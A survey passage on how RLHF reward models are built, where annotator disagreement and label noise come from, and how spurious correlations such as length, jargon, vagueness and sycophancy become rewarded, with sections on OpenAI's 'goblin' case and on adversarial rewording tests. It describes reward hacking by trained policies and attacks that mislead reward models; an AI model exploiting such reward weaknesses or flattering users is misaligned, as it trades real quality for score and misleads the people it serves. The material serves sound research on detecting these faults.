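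Some reward models score a response separately on attributes such as accuracy, helpfulness and verbosity, then combine the scores. Zhong and colleagues describe one that uses a small added network, called a gating layer, to weight each attribute according to the task. A developer can see which attribute raised a score and change its weight, but training such a model usually requires a rating for each attribute instead of a single choice between responses.

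A pairwise model reads both answers together, so it can detect that they give different dates and assess which is right. It cannot easily score one answer alone, and comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgements. These judgements may also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, which cannot happen when each answer is scored separately.

Generative reward models generate text before giving a judgment, and according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a growing number of them start by stating their criteria. These criteria can come from people, another language model or the reward model itself.

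DeepSeek-GRM, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, takes the last approach. Given a prompt and any number of answers, it writes principles suited to the prompt, uses them to criticise each answer, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Its training has two stages. In the first, the researchers sample several judgements for each prompt and discard those that disagree with the label, along with prompts on which every judgement is right. The model learns to imitate the remaining judgements. In the second, the model is trained by reinforcement learning and receives a reward of 1 if it gives the preferred answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

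Because the model samples its text, repeated runs produce different principles and scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues add up the scores from up to 32 runs, with the answers in a new order each time. They also train a separate scalar model, called a meta reward model, to predict which runs are sound, and count only the half it rates higher. The table below compares models they trained from the same 27-billion-parameter language model on compatible data. The figures show how often, in percent, each model picked the best answer. PPE Preference consists of real human preferences, PPE Correctness has answers that are definitely right or wrong, and RewardBench and RMB cover a mixture of tasks.

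| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs with meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

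On individual benchmarks, the gaps between the two models are large and go in both directions. The generative model beats the scalar one by 11 points on RMB with a single run, but the scalar model is the best of the five at predicting human preferences, even when the generative model is run 32 times. Removing the generative model's written principles lowered its average by 2.4 points, so they help, but their quality matters. In a preliminary trial on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written, and 77.8% with only those principles that had led to the right verdict. The last figure shows how much good principles could add, but selecting them this way requires already knowing the label.

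RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a generative reward model that compares two answers. It first classifies the request as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning request, it solves the problem and compares both answers with its own solution. For a chat request, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria, justifies it, and then judges the answers. The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for matching the label and −1 for missing it.

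On RewardBench, this training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.8% to 91.4%. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 83.1% on hard chat comparisons and from 86.3% to 95.2% on reasoning, but did not improve on ordinary chat, where the model already scored about 95%. Writing out the reasoning also helped. RM-R1 averaged 81.2% across three benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for a version that learned to give only the verdict.

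Liu, Wang and colleagues had been less favourable towards long reasoning. On 300 RewardBench items, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, judged less accurately than one of their own models trained for judging. Chen and colleagues, however, found that accuracy rose steadily as they increased the reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. They trained the model to judge at each limit, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had no such training. Long reasoning therefore seems to help once a model has learned what to reason about.

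The written reasoning is easier to inspect than a number, but it can be wrong. In an example from Chen and colleagues, RM-R1 compares two lists of the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. It gives accuracy 40% of the weight and marks one list down for including vision loss, among other items, although eye damage is a recognised complication of the disease. The reinforcement-learning stages of both models reward only agreement with the label, so a generative model can learn an annotator's bias and give a persuasive reason for it.

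Larger and cleaner datasets may matter more than the form of the reward model's output. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million comparisons from public sources and trained eight scalar reward models on a selected 26 million, using the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The best of these, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 77.3% on PPE Preference, ten points above DeepSeek-GRM's best result. The comparison is not controlled, because the two projects used different base models and data, but it shows that a scalar model with ordinary training can outperform more elaborate ones.

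### How often annotators agree

The InstructGPT figures are a common reference point. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who supplied the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while a separate group hired without a screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of its training annotators with 72.4% accuracy, nearly three points higher than for annotators whose labels were not in its training data.

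More recent agreement rates are similar or lower. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, collected four judgements per pair from native English speakers with university degrees. Agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 types of task. These rates are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's because annotators could declare a tie and the researchers compared each annotator with the other three. Gehrmann's human raters agreed 73% of the time, but they were judging factual support, not preference.

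Agreement limits the accuracy that a reward model can show when a developer tests it on single labels. Suppose one answer in every pair is truly better, and each annotator picks it with the same probability $a$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}\;=\;a^2+(1-a)^2$$

Setting this to 0.73 gives $a\approx 0.84$. A perfect reward model would then match a single label only 84% of the time, because the annotator would be wrong the other 16% of the time. If the InstructGPT reward model's errors were also independent of the annotators' errors, its measured accuracy of 72.4% would mean it picked the better answer about 83% of the time, nearly as often as a single annotator.

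These assumptions are generous, because some pairs are much harder than others. At the other extreme, suppose annotators always agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the remaining 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, because half of the random choices coincide. But no model can predict random choices better than chance, so the best possible accuracy is also 73%, and the InstructGPT model had almost reached it. An agreement rate of 73% is compatible with any ceiling between 73% and 84%. Only repeated labels on the same pairs can show where in this range a dataset's ceiling lies.

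High agreement does not show that labels are good either, because a shared bias raises it too.

### Noise and bias compared

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why random mistakes are less dangerous than a shared preference for the wrong thing. Suppose annotators accidentally reverse a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their labels, regardless of what the answers contain. An answer with a true score advantage of $d$ then wins with probability

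$$P_{\text{noisy}}\;=\;\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d)$$

If the true rewards of two answers differ by 2, the better answer should win 88% of the time. If 20% of the labels are reversed, it wins 73% of the time, and the fitted gap falls to about 1. The noise moves every win rate towards 50% by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same, and more labels make it clearer. For two closely matched answers, a developer needs nearly three times as many labels as without the noise to be equally confident about which one wins.

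Label noise has a lasting effect on the gaps between fitted scores, shrinking large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 20% of labels reversed, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, so no fitted gap can exceed about 1.4. A true gap of 4 shrinks to about 1.3, and a true gap of 2 shrinks to about 1. An outstanding answer therefore scores only slightly higher than a good one, and training pushes the policy less strongly toward the outstanding answer. Lowering $\beta$ compensates for the average shrinkage but cannot restore the original proportions.

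Now suppose that annotators never click by accident but give an answer an extra 0.5 points for every 100 words. One answer is better by 1 point and 300 words shorter. The longer answer gets a 1.5-point bonus relative to the shorter one, so the better answer ends up half a point behind and wins only 38% of the time. With 100 labels, the developer might be unsure which answer wins, but with 10,000 the developer would be wrongly certain that the longer answer is better.

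Real mistakes rarely fit either description perfectly. Annotators pick the worse response more often in difficult pairs than in easy ones, which distorts the gaps between reward scores but usually leaves their order intact. Hosking and colleagues' annotators missed errors in confident answers, and those mistakes act more like a bias.

### Disagreement that is not error

Both examples assume that one answer is really better. Often two annotators choose differently because they want different things, and neither is mistaken. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the annotator is, how that person understood the instructions, and which criterion the developer asked for. In HH-RLHF, half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and the other half record which was less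 harmful. A reward model trained on all of them receives only the prompt and the answers, not the criterion.

Bradley–Terry training provably combines conflicting labels by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the alternatives. The result can differ from what a majority wants. For example, if 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, a majority prefers A to both alternatives. But B ranks first because its average win rate is 72.5%, compared with 55% for A.

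| Answer | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the fitted model gives B the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. Without C in the dataset, A would have come first, so an answer that nobody ranks first can determine which of the two stronger answers the policy learns to write. The paper's formula also gives each answer half a win against itself, which changes the averages to 53%, 65% and 32% for A, B and C but not their order.

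This also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the average win rates would become 55% for A, 45% for B and 50% for C, and A would win. A paid annotator has little incentive to do this, but an organised group of users rating answers to political questions might.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the failure to respect majorities as an inherited weakness of RLHF, and argues that every objective for learning preferences contains a rule for collective decisions. The rule in RLHF does have some merit. In the example, 45% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B may well be the better compromise for an assistant that gives everyone the same answer.

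Comparisons also do not record how strongly people feel, which is a more serious problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students in the United States on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. Suppose including this information lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Average satisfaction rises by 3.2 points, yet users prefer the answer without the information in 80% of comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They add that giving more weight to the strongest feelings could also be dangerous, since a small group may care intensely about something harmful.

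The Borda result assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to assign any scores, and pairs sampled uniformly at random. Real preference datasets do not meet these conditions. If a developer mostly shows annotators A against B, the majority's preference for A has more influence and can put A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites work by Dai and Fleisig on a deeper difference from elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of related answers, and that range changes during training. The theorem is best read as describing the direction in which training resolves conflicts, not exactly what a particular reward model will prefer.

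### Remedies and what they achieve

**Repeated labels.** The simplest response to noise is to ask more people about the same pair. If each annotator independently finds the better answer 84% of the time, a majority of three finds it 93% of the time, and a majority of five about 97%. In the length example, repetition makes the labels worse, because the better answer wins 38% of individual votes but only 32% of three-person majorities. A majority label also hides the difference between a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote. Developers can preserve it by training on the proportion of votes, so that a 2–1 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.7.

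**Corrected losses.** If a developer knows that annotators reverse 20% of labels at random, the formula for $P_{\text{noisy}}$ can replace $\sigma(d)$ in the loss. Training then recovers the true gap of 2 from a 73% win rate. The correction depends on a good estimate of the error rate. If the developer assumes 20% when annotators make no such errors, an 88% win rate exceeds the formula's maximum of 80%, and the fitted gap grows without limit. The correction also treats a stable minority preference as labeling error.

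Evidence that more complicated losses help is weak. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared published reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model, and found that every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original. They caution that this may not hold for other models. Their study also compared finished models and did not run a controlled test of corrections for random errors.

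Filtering out suspect comparisons has better support, provided people are involved. Liu, Zeng and colleagues began with eight rounds of labelling, which produced about a million comparisons. People labelled a small part of the data under a strict protocol that required them to look up facts and have code run. Language models labelled the rest, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. After each round, the researchers tested a reward model on the human labels and searched for new pairs like those it had got wrong.

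They then applied the results to tens of millions more comparisons without human labelling. They kept an existing label if the reward model agreed with it; otherwise, language models judged the pair again. Another filter used a second reward model, trained only on labels that people had verified. It kept a pair only if this model agreed with the label and either the language models or the first reward model did too.

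In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. Adding filtered comparisons improved it steadily, and adding the rejected comparisons with their labels reversed improved it further. The 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6 when its training data included reversed comparisons from the 14 million that the researchers had set aside.

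Human judgement accounted for much of the benefit. In a one-round trial, human filtering raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to their gain. Human annotation helped more when annotators had more information and tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point variation between comparable samples. Adding notes on what a good answer to each prompt needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 3.2.

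Filtering deletes minority views when labels reflect taste or values and the filter's standard comes from pooled labels. Suppose 18% of the labels on layout favour paragraphs over bullet points, in line with the minority in Community Alignment. A reward model trained on all the labels gives bullet points an 82% chance of winning, so its prediction contradicts every label that favours paragraphs. If the language models that re-judge the pairs also favour bullet points, the filter removes or reverses those labels. The resulting labels all favour bullet points, and the next reward model learns that bullet points are always better.

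The benchmark averages that Liu, Zeng and colleagues report do not show whose preferences were removed with the rejected labels. To find out, a developer can return some rejected pairs to the people who labelled them, who will usually correct a slip but repeat a real preference. Comparing rejection rates across groups of annotators would show whether the filter rejects some groups' labels more often than others'. In the first stage of their work, Liu, Zeng and colleagues had language models assess how objective and how controversial each comparison was, to keep the sample varied. A developer could use the same assessments to apply the filter only to pairs that have a definite answer.

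**Distributional reward models.** Instead of removing disagreement, a reward model can represent it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that A beats B becomes

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)\;=\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

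where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. The spread represents disagreement in the labels, so it need not shrink as data accumulate. A developer can use it to be cautious, by ranking answers on a score near the bottom of their range. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 1st-percentile score of about −3.7, so it would lose to an answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

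The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF without telling the models whether a label recorded helpfulness or harmlessness. They measured how often each reward model preferred an unsafe answer when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to harmless requests.

| Training labels | Reward model | Prefers unsafe answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
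|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | The same, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | The same, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Representing the disagreement made the models safer only when the researchers ranked answers cautiously. The categorical model then ranked unsafe answers higher about half as often as the standard one did, but its helpfulness accuracy fell by 2 points. The experiment tested how the reward models ranked answers and did not train a policy on them. Caution suits safety better than questions of taste or politics, because giving a low score to every answer that divides people would favour bland answers and let a small group veto an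 answer that most people find useful.

The spread can also reveal a conflict the developer had not noticed. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. A drop like this suggests that the labels depend on information missing from the reward model's input.

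**Personalised reward models.** If the developer knows what the conflicting labels depend on, the reward model can take it as an input. Given information about the user, a personalised model could score A highest for 55% of people in the earlier example and B highest for the rest. The HH-RLHF results give a rough idea of how much such information can improve accuracy. A standard model trained only on helpfulness labels was 4.4 points more accurate about helpfulness than one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels with no indication of which was which.

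Often nobody has recorded the relevant context, for example when two annotators interpret the same instruction differently. Individual users also supply few labels. Even after 20 comparisons between paragraphs and bullet points, the margin of error on a person's preference can exceed 20 percentage points either way. A model fitted to one person learns that person's biases along with their tastes, so someone who rewards flattery will get more of it.

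## Spurious correlations: how they form and how to test for them

A spurious correlation exists when a feature is more common in the preferred answers in the training data but doesn't make an answer better. Common examples of such features are bullet points, technical vocabulary and extra length. A reward model can learn to reward these features even when its annotators are careful, which makes it vulnerable to reward hacking.

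### How a surface feature becomes a reward

A spurious correlation starts when a feature appears more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Annotators may favour the feature, as they do with confident wording, or they may ignore it while the better answers happen to have it. Suppose that annotators always choose the more accurate answer and ignore layout, but that 70% of accurate answers use bullet points and only 40% of inaccurate ones do, perhaps because a stronger language model wrote most of the accurate ones. When an accurate answer is paired with an inaccurate one, the accurate answer alone has bullet points in 42% of pairs (0.7 × 0.6), and the inaccurate answer alone has them in 12% (0.3 × 0.4). So when just one answer has bullet points, it wins 78% of the time (0.42 / 0.54).

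A reward model can lower its Bradley–Terry loss by using any feature that helps predict the labels. If it could judge accuracy perfectly, it would not need to use bullet points, but they are much easier to detect than accuracy. A model given only the layout would minimise the loss by giving bullet points a bonus of log 3.5, or about 1.25. A real reward model has some evidence about accuracy, so its bonus would usually be smaller. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

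The policy then magnifies the bonus. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined a sample of training data in which annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had any. That preference corresponds to a score gap of only 0.176, but with $\beta=0.05$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using jargon by $e^{0.176/0.05}$, or about 34. If the policy used jargon in 10% of its answers before training, it would use it in 79% afterwards. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, and a reward model may learn a larger or smaller bonus than the 0.176 calculated from the raw imbalance.

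Annotators in this example would have seen jargon in a small share of answers and found it slightly appealing or at least harmless. They would never have judged a chatbot that uses jargon in four out of five answers, because they compare only two answers at a time. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies learn to produce such features because doing so is easier than reasoning better.

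### Length as the first test case

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the longer answers that RLHF produces mainly to the reward models. Researchers had noticed the increase in length early, but most had dismissed it as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models and policies from a 7-billion-parameter language model on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and conversations in which a language model was prompted to write better and worse replies (RLCD).

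| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels matched by always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Labels matched by the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
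| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored barely higher after training, so almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length. With $L$ as a target length, the reward was

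$$R(y)\;=\;1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The length-trained policies did about as well as those trained on a learned reward. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour longer answers, but that does not fully explain the result. Choosing the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those of the length-trained policies. The KL penalty seems to have helped, since the length-trained policies' win rates fell to 53% and 51% without it. The penalty discourages repetitive padding, so a policy trained to write longer answers may have to add description instead.

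Raters in the WebGPT comparisons preferred longer answers only slightly, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's predictions on each training example. On most examples, the model gave the two answers similar scores. Its confident predictions, both right and wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. The model had apparently learned to favour length from a small set of easy examples and then applied that rule widely.

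This also explains why evening out the data did not reliably fix the problem. Removing comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, close to guessing, so it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. These are small models from 2023, and some newer reward models penalise length directly.

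### The goblins in ChatGPT

Between late 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, which the company investigated in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not alarmed at first, since a single goblin in an answer could be harmless or even charming.

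The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found it concentrated in one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality, "Nerdy", were to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

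OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI does not say how it built this reward, so it may not have come from human comparisons, but the case still shows that a reward meant to encourage playfulness can also favour particular words.

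OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins also increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often during training. Some of its outputs then became examples for a later stage in which models learn by imitation, and that stage does not depend on the personality setting. A search of GPT-5.5's imitation data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

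OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

The audit doesn't show whether the creature words themselves raised the scores. The reward was meant to favour playful answers, and playful answers are more likely to mention goblins, so the outputs with creatures may have scored higher for their general tone. To test this, OpenAI would have to remove the creature word from an answer, leave the rest unchanged and score the answer again.

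### The paired-answer test

A test of this kind needs a standard for how the score should change when the feature changes. Some features should never affect which answer wins, such as a random web address added to the end of both. The value of others depends on the prompt. An extra paragraph helps someone who wants to understand a diagnosis but not someone who asked for the capital of Peru. The same is true of lists, technical terms and agreement with the user. Singhal and colleagues note that length can be a legitimate sign of a more informative answer, but a reward model that gives length the same bonus everywhere will be wrong on many prompts even if the bonus is right on average. For these features, the standard has to come from people judging the same answers.

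The simplest approach is to collect answers with and without the feature and compare their average scores, but the result can be badly misleading. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which negative answers also have more typos. The comparison would then show an effect of negativity even if the reward model responded only to typos.

A better test takes one answer and has a language model add the feature while changing nothing else. The trouble is that language models rarely change nothing else. Asked to make an answer more positive, GPT-4o will usually correct its spelling too. Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the answer twice, once to add the feature and again to remove it, and to compare the two rewritten versions. For an answer $y$ that starts without the feature, the estimated effect is

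$$\delta\;=\;r\big(x,\,y^{+}\big)-r\big(x,\,y^{+-}\big)$$

where $y^{+}$ is the answer with the feature added and $y^{+-}$ is that version with the feature taken out again. Both versions have corrected spelling, so the correction cancels out. The original answer is not used in the comparison.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is unbiased under two conditions. The accidental changes must not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature, and they must affect the score by the same amount in either case. The first condition may not hold for length, because a model may add information when it lengthens an answer and cut some when it shortens one. Reading a sample of the pairs is therefore a useful check that their content still matches.

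The invented scores below illustrate the calculation for five pairs that differ in their use of jargon. "People" means the majority of three annotators.

| Pair | Score, plain | Score, jargon | Difference | Model prefers | People prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | +0.7 | Jargon | Plain |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 | Jargon | Jargon |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | −0.3 | Plain | Jargon |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | +0.8 | Jargon | Plain |
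| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | +0.3 | Jargon | Jargon |

The model prefers jargon in four of the five pairs (80%) and people prefer it in three (60%), so the excess preference is 20 percentage points. The model and the people disagree on pairs 1, 3 and 4, a disagreement rate of 60%. Disagreement can be high even when the excess is small, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the excess. A model with no excess preference may therefore still prefer jargon on the wrong prompts. The average difference in score, 0.4, shows the size of the bonus for jargon.

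A real test needs many more pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the excess preference can reach about 14 points in either direction.

Developers can look for spurious correlations inside the reward model instead of rewriting answers. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) offers software for both approaches, with paired probes for length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and repetition. A scalar reward model's score is a sum of contributions from its internal components, so it is easy to list the components that seem to matter most. Nadaf ranked the components this way in two open reward models, using about 695 comparisons for each, then swapped each component's activity between the preferred and rejected answers to measure how much the score changed. The rankings by contribution and by measured change had a correlation of −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, so a component's apparent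 contribution was no guide to its actual effect.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the paired-answer test on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They compared the results with both human judgements and training data.

The researchers used 100 prompts for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, these were real questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. GPT-4o wrote the answers and produced the pairs by double rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers from Britain and the United States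 judged all the pairs except those for vagueness, which three of the researchers judged because the questions were specialised.

The study covered four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. On average, the models' scores contradicted the human majority's preference on 39.4% of pairs. The models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time.

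The results for jargon and structure show why the human judgements are necessary. Without them, the reward models would seem neutral on jargon and seriously biased towards structure. The models chose the answer with jargon 47.5% of the time, about 27 points more often than people did (20.9%), and disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. They chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The instruction used to remove structure is unclear, because the paper's appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery in its place.

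The reward models chose vague answers about 61% of the time, well above the human rate. On sycophancy, they chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were also tested as judges, chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

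To see where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, the figure used above. The researchers then calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the choices on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation across the five features was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so the models tended to favour features that people mildly disliked.

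The imbalance in the training data explains only part of this. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training data as on the rewritten pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter answer. A surplus of long winners therefore cannot explain why the models score longer answers higher. Singhal and colleagues' finding about easy examples may explain it, since a feature can dominate a model's confident predictions without being much more common among winners overall.

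To correct the reward models, the researchers looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer and kept the original label, so the answer with the feature always lost. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary Arena comparisons. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

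| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

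The correction clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. It also reduced the models' preference for length, but did not noticeably improve their agreement with people's choices there, so the models may still favour length on the wrong prompts. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well as training on each separately.

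Disagreement may even have risen for structure and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the models initially had no excess preference for either feature. The design of the new pairs makes this explanation likely. The feature was added to an answer that had already lost without it, so the model learns to associate the feature with losing answers. This creates a new spurious correlation in the opposite direction, which helps only where it offsets an existing one.

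The study used only single questions in English, so it does not show how these preferences develop over a longer conversation, where flattery may matter more.

### Sensitivity to rewording

Features that never matter are easier to test, because nobody needs to judge the new versions. If a change preserves the meaning, or affects both answers equally, the better answer should still score higher. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to the comparisons in RewardBench. Some were simple additions, such as quotation marks around the text. Others imitated everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases, and text converted to speech and back. The rest were specific to particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a program.

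Researchers altered the text of RewardBench comparisons in 28 ways and tested ten of the benchmark's highest-scoring reward models, seven scalar and three generative. Accuracy fell substantially for both types. In one example, a leading model reversed its preference after a few words changed but the meaning did not. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original comparisons lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so the usual ranking of reward models may not show which is best on new text. Some changes were designed to mislead the models. One added the comment "bad" to the end of every line of a correct program and "good" to the end of every line of an incorrect one. Accuracy often fell below chance under such changes, but everyday noise also caused large drops.

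In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Some of its original accuracy had therefore come from recognising the format. A test set can contain the same kind of spurious correlation as training data and hide a model's reliance on it.

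Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase, which made it more robust to changes it had never seen in training. On ordinary chat, its accuracy under these changes was 82.6%, compared with 78.3% for a model with standard training. Accuracy on the original comparisons fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, perhaps partly because the model relied less on shortcuts. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers or selected answers for further training, a language-model judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained model up to 59% of the time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same set of changes to compare other training methods.

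### Preferences inherited from the pretrained model

Christian and colleagues found that a reward model inherits some preferences from the language model it was built from. They put questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to ten leading open reward models and scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work they had compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom".

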